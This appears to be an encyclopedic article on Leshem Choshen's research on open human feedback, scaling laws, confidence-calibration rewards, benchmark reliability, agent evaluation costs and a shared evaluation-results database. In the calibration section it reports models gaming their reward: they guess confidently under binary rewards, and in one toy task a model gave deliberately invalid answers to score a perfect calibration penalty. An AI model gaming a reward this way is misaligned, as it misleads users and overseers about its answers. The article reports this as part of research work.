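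Choshen created ShareLM with Abend and Shachar Don-Yehiya, the lead author of ColD Fusion. It combines an open collection of conversations with a plugin that lets people contribute their own, and Choshen describes himself as a "proud" donor. IBM Research lists the ShareLM paper among its 2025 publications. In November 2025, Choshen reported that more than 4.5 million conversations were open for research in ShareLM's format. About 2 million came from a single release by another researcher, Yuntian Deng, so the total is a better measure of how much data is available than of how many people have chosen to donate.

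*The Future of Open Human Feedback*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, made the general case for pooling human feedback. Choshen led its 20 authors, who came from 15 institutions.

Two of his Bluesky posts from September 2025 help explain why this kind of data is valuable. In one, he described how Raffel and Nikhil Kandpal calculated that paying people to write a language model's training data, even at $3.80 an hour, would cost many times more than the computing. "Luckily (?), companies don't pay for the data", Choshen added. In the other, he discussed a study in which people did little better than chance at predicting which of a model's answers would be helpful. If that is right, asking people which answer they prefer is a poor substitute for observing what happens when they use one.

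Feedback from the public also carries a risk, and in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) Choshen and his coauthors warned that users can abuse it.

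## Predicting and measuring models: work with Jacob Andreas and at IBM

Merging and BabyLM were meant to let more people build models. At the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and at IBM, Choshen also worked on reducing the resources needed to measure how good a model is or predict how good it will be.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers choosing between two training datasets can rarely afford to train a large model on each. Instead, they usually use a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller training runs to predict how well a larger model will do. Scaling laws had become popular, but "no one really tested how good they are", Choshen said in MIT News's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training and budget maximization* (2025).

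Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested them on the published records of 485 models. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The models came from more than 40 families, each made up of models with the same design and kind of training data but different sizes or amounts of training. The researchers fitted more than 1,000 laws, all with a formula that was already in wide use:

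*L* = e^*E* + e^*A* / *N*^α + e^*B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The other five numbers are fitted to each family. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. If α were 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the second term.

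To test a law, the researchers fitted it to the smaller models in a family and then used it to predict the loss of the largest ones. The best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. It would be hard to do better, because training the same model again from different random weights can change its loss by up to 3.5 percent.

Choshen and colleagues considered predictions with errors of up to 20 percent useful, since some training choices make a difference that large. This seems generous, because assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 percent, and many of the choices they surveyed change the loss by 10 percent or less. An inaccurate law can still be used to pick the better of two options if it is wrong in the same direction for both, but their measure of error doesn't include direction.

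Their most useful advice is to include checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save partway through training. Researchers had mostly used only the final loss of each run. Developers usually adjust the size of the training steps to the planned length of the run, so a half-finished long run is not equivalent to a complete short one. Including the checkpoints still made predictions much more accurate, and it requires no extra training because the half-trained model is, as Choshen told MIT News, "just a byproduct of what you did".

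The exception is the first 10 billion tokens of training, when the loss is erratic. Leaving them out reduced the error for some model families from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

Small models closer in size to the target usually gave better predictions, but one model with atypical results could distort the fit. The guide therefore recommends training at least five models of different sizes rather than one or two big ones. A developer with more money can train the target model itself for about 30 percent of its run and extrapolate from there.

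Someone who can train only one small model can take part of the formula from another model family. With this method, checkpoints of an OLMo model with 1 billion weights predicted the loss of one with 7 billion to within 1 percent, but predicting an OPT model with 175 billion weights from one with 8.7 billion gave an error of 37 percent. A developer has no obvious way to know in advance how well the method will work for a new family.

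The experiments also predicted only loss, not skill at a particular task. Even so, the advice has been useful outside language modeling. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, draws on the guide and deals with random variation by training every model five times. The guide describes such repetition as wasteful for language models and recommends spending the money on models of different sizes instead.

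### Training a model to state its confidence

Choshen and Andreas also worked on whether a model can indicate how far to trust its answers. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are usually trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake, so guessing confidently is a good strategy. In his doctoral work, Choshen had already found that training with rewards could make a translation program's most probable words even more probable, whatever the reward.

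Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper with Choshen and Andreas among its authors, had the model give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer and changed the reward to

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, while a wrong answer at 0.2 earns only −0.04.

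If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating exactly *p*. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A common alternative penalty for bad confidence lacks this second property. It uses logarithms and has no upper limit, so a very uncertain model can do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy task in which a model had to guess which of five options would come next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, which made its confidence perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.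 This didn't happen on ordinary questions, although the results were slightly worse than with the squared penalty.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained one version on mathematics problems and another on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

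The table compares the new reward with the ordinary one. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right, so a perfect score is zero.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, new reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
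| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five unfamiliar sets, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, described this as reducing calibration error by up to 90 percent with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy did fall in three of the four comparisons, but by less than two points, a small loss compared with the improvement in calibration.

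The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An average gap of more than 20 percentage points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model answered 12 percent correctly and had a calibration error of 0.34. It could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

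Other researchers have since had mixed results. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports the basic idea. In its tests on small models, rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards with a squared penalty produced good calibration. In *Scaling with Confidence* (2026), however, a small Llama model became better calibrated but less accurate than one trained with the ordinary reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt on a model with 14 billion weights. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, although its accuracy never exceeded 81 percent. The researchers did little tuning, so this result is better evidence that the method can be hard to get working than that it fails on larger models.

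A more basic problem is that good calibration does not necessarily help a user decide which answers to accept. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a user who can tolerate only 5 percent errors cannot use those scores to pick out a safer group of answers.

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) measured the share of mathematics answers that such a user could accept. It was 0.8 percent with the reward that Choshen and his coauthors used, and 42.4 percent with a new reward that compares the model's confidence across different questions. Overall accuracy was the same. For anyone who wants to automate the easy cases and send the rest to a person, that share matters more than the calibration error.

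### Shrinking a benchmark

Choshen's early criticism of reference-based metrics was about validity, or whether a score measures what it should. At IBM he also studied reliability, or whether the result would stay the same if the testers made slightly different choices.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, with Choshen as last author, examined HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford University. HELM had about 65,000 examples in 16 groups of tasks, called scenarios, and testing one model could cost more than $10,000.

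The researchers took the published results of 37 models and simulated 1,000 alternative versions of the benchmark by drawing its parts at random. They checked how closely each version's ranking matched the original. Their measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for that agreement. A high value means the choice being tested, such as which examples to include, hardly affects the result.

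HELM had far more examples than it needed. With a tenth of them, the ranking was nearly the same, and with one four-hundredth, the models still fell into the same small groups. The ranking was much more sensitive to the choice of scenarios, and a different, equally reasonable set of 16 could easily have changed both the order and the winner. Using fewer examples from each dataset is therefore a better way to save money than dropping whole datasets, as some shortened benchmarks had done.

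Even the full benchmark could not reliably separate a model from the one ranked just below it. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computing was enough to rank them correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that it was pointless to discuss which model ranked first.

Part of the trouble was HELM's main score, the average share of other models that a model beat. If model A beats model B on two tests out of three, A scores 67 percent and B scores 33 percent. B's developer could then enter two more versions of B, each slightly worse on every test. A still wins two tests out of three against each of them, so it stays at 67 percent. B beats both weaker versions on every test and rises to 78 percent, taking first place without having improved. Something similar happened in HELM, where the top two models, from OpenAI and Cohere, changed places depending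 on whether a weaker Cohere model was included.

The researchers also designed Flash-HELM, a procedure that needs less computing. It tests a new model on a few examples first and adds more only if the model might rank high, because the exact rank of a poor model matters to few people. On seven models that had played no part in the analysis, the ranks were close to HELM's own, with up to 200 times less computing. HELM's software later included the procedure. The study covered only one benchmark, though, and because Flash-HELM approximates HELM's ranking, it also reproduces that ranking's flaws.

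### The cost of testing agents

HELM mostly asked for a single response to each question. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), a Hugging Face article by Choshen and three coauthors, argues that the savings mostly disappear with these tests. Benchmarks like HELM can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the ranking, but the best result for agent benchmarks was a factor of 2 to 3.5. That reduction came from keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, which 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts had completed. Each remaining task still requires a long and expensive run. The 2 to 3.5 figure comes from one researcher's method, so someone may yet find a better one.

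The article collects the prices of several tests:

- The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks.
- Testing one agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost up to $2,829. Spending more did not guarantee a better result, as one agent scored 28.5 percent for about that price and another scored 57.6 percent for $1,686.
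- Testing one agent on PaperBench, which requires it to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, cost about $9,500, including more than $1,300 for another model to grade the work.

These prices mostly cover one attempt at each task, but agents are inconsistent. On one customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Some questions about an agent need fewer repetitions, but a tester who runs everything once cannot tell how much of a small difference in scores is luck.

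Choshen and his coauthors were most concerned about who could still afford to check the leading models. They wrote that universities, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. If only the companies that build the models can pay for reliable tests, outsiders have to take those companies' results on trust. Choshen's worry about concentrated power therefore applies to evaluating models as well as building them.

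The article proposes that testers publish detailed results so that others don't have to pay to repeat the same tests. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This is doubtful for agents, since using a result twice halves the cost and choosing tasks of medium difficulty already saves at least as much. It is more plausible for benchmarks in which the agent or tester has to train new models, because there is no general method for shrinking them.

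### Every Eval Ever

Sharing results is useful only if other people can interpret them. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Choshen said that "the evaluation decisions people make are almost always based on gut feeling" because data about tests is so scattered. Every Eval Ever is a common format and public database for test results. It grew out of a workshop he helped lead in 2024.

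The database keeps conflicting scores, along with details that might explain the differences. For example, it includes scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and whether a high score is good or bad. It can also include the model's individual answers. Contributors may leave fields blank, because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results.

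By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats. IBM Research later put the number of results at about 230,000 and the cost of reproducing them at up to $370,000, excluding the more expensive tests of agents. Coverage is uneven, as five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

Batzner and colleagues used the database to trace the causes of several disagreements between scores. For example, Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was 5.47 in one program and 8.79 in another. Its predictions were equally good in both, but the first program averaged over tokens and the second over whole words.

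The researchers also reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the answers one by one. In one test, the old and new runs had used different examples because the order of the data had changed. In another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only blank answers, all scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low score. Comparing only the average scores would not have revealed either problem.

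The format cannot supply information that testers never recorded. In 98 percent of the results, the service or software that ran the model is unknown. Companies can still withhold their settings, although the database makes the omission visible.

A common format also can't make a bad test valid. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the scoring may reward the wrong thing. In the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the time. Detailed records could help someone notice such a flaw, but the benchmark's designers would still have to change the scoring.
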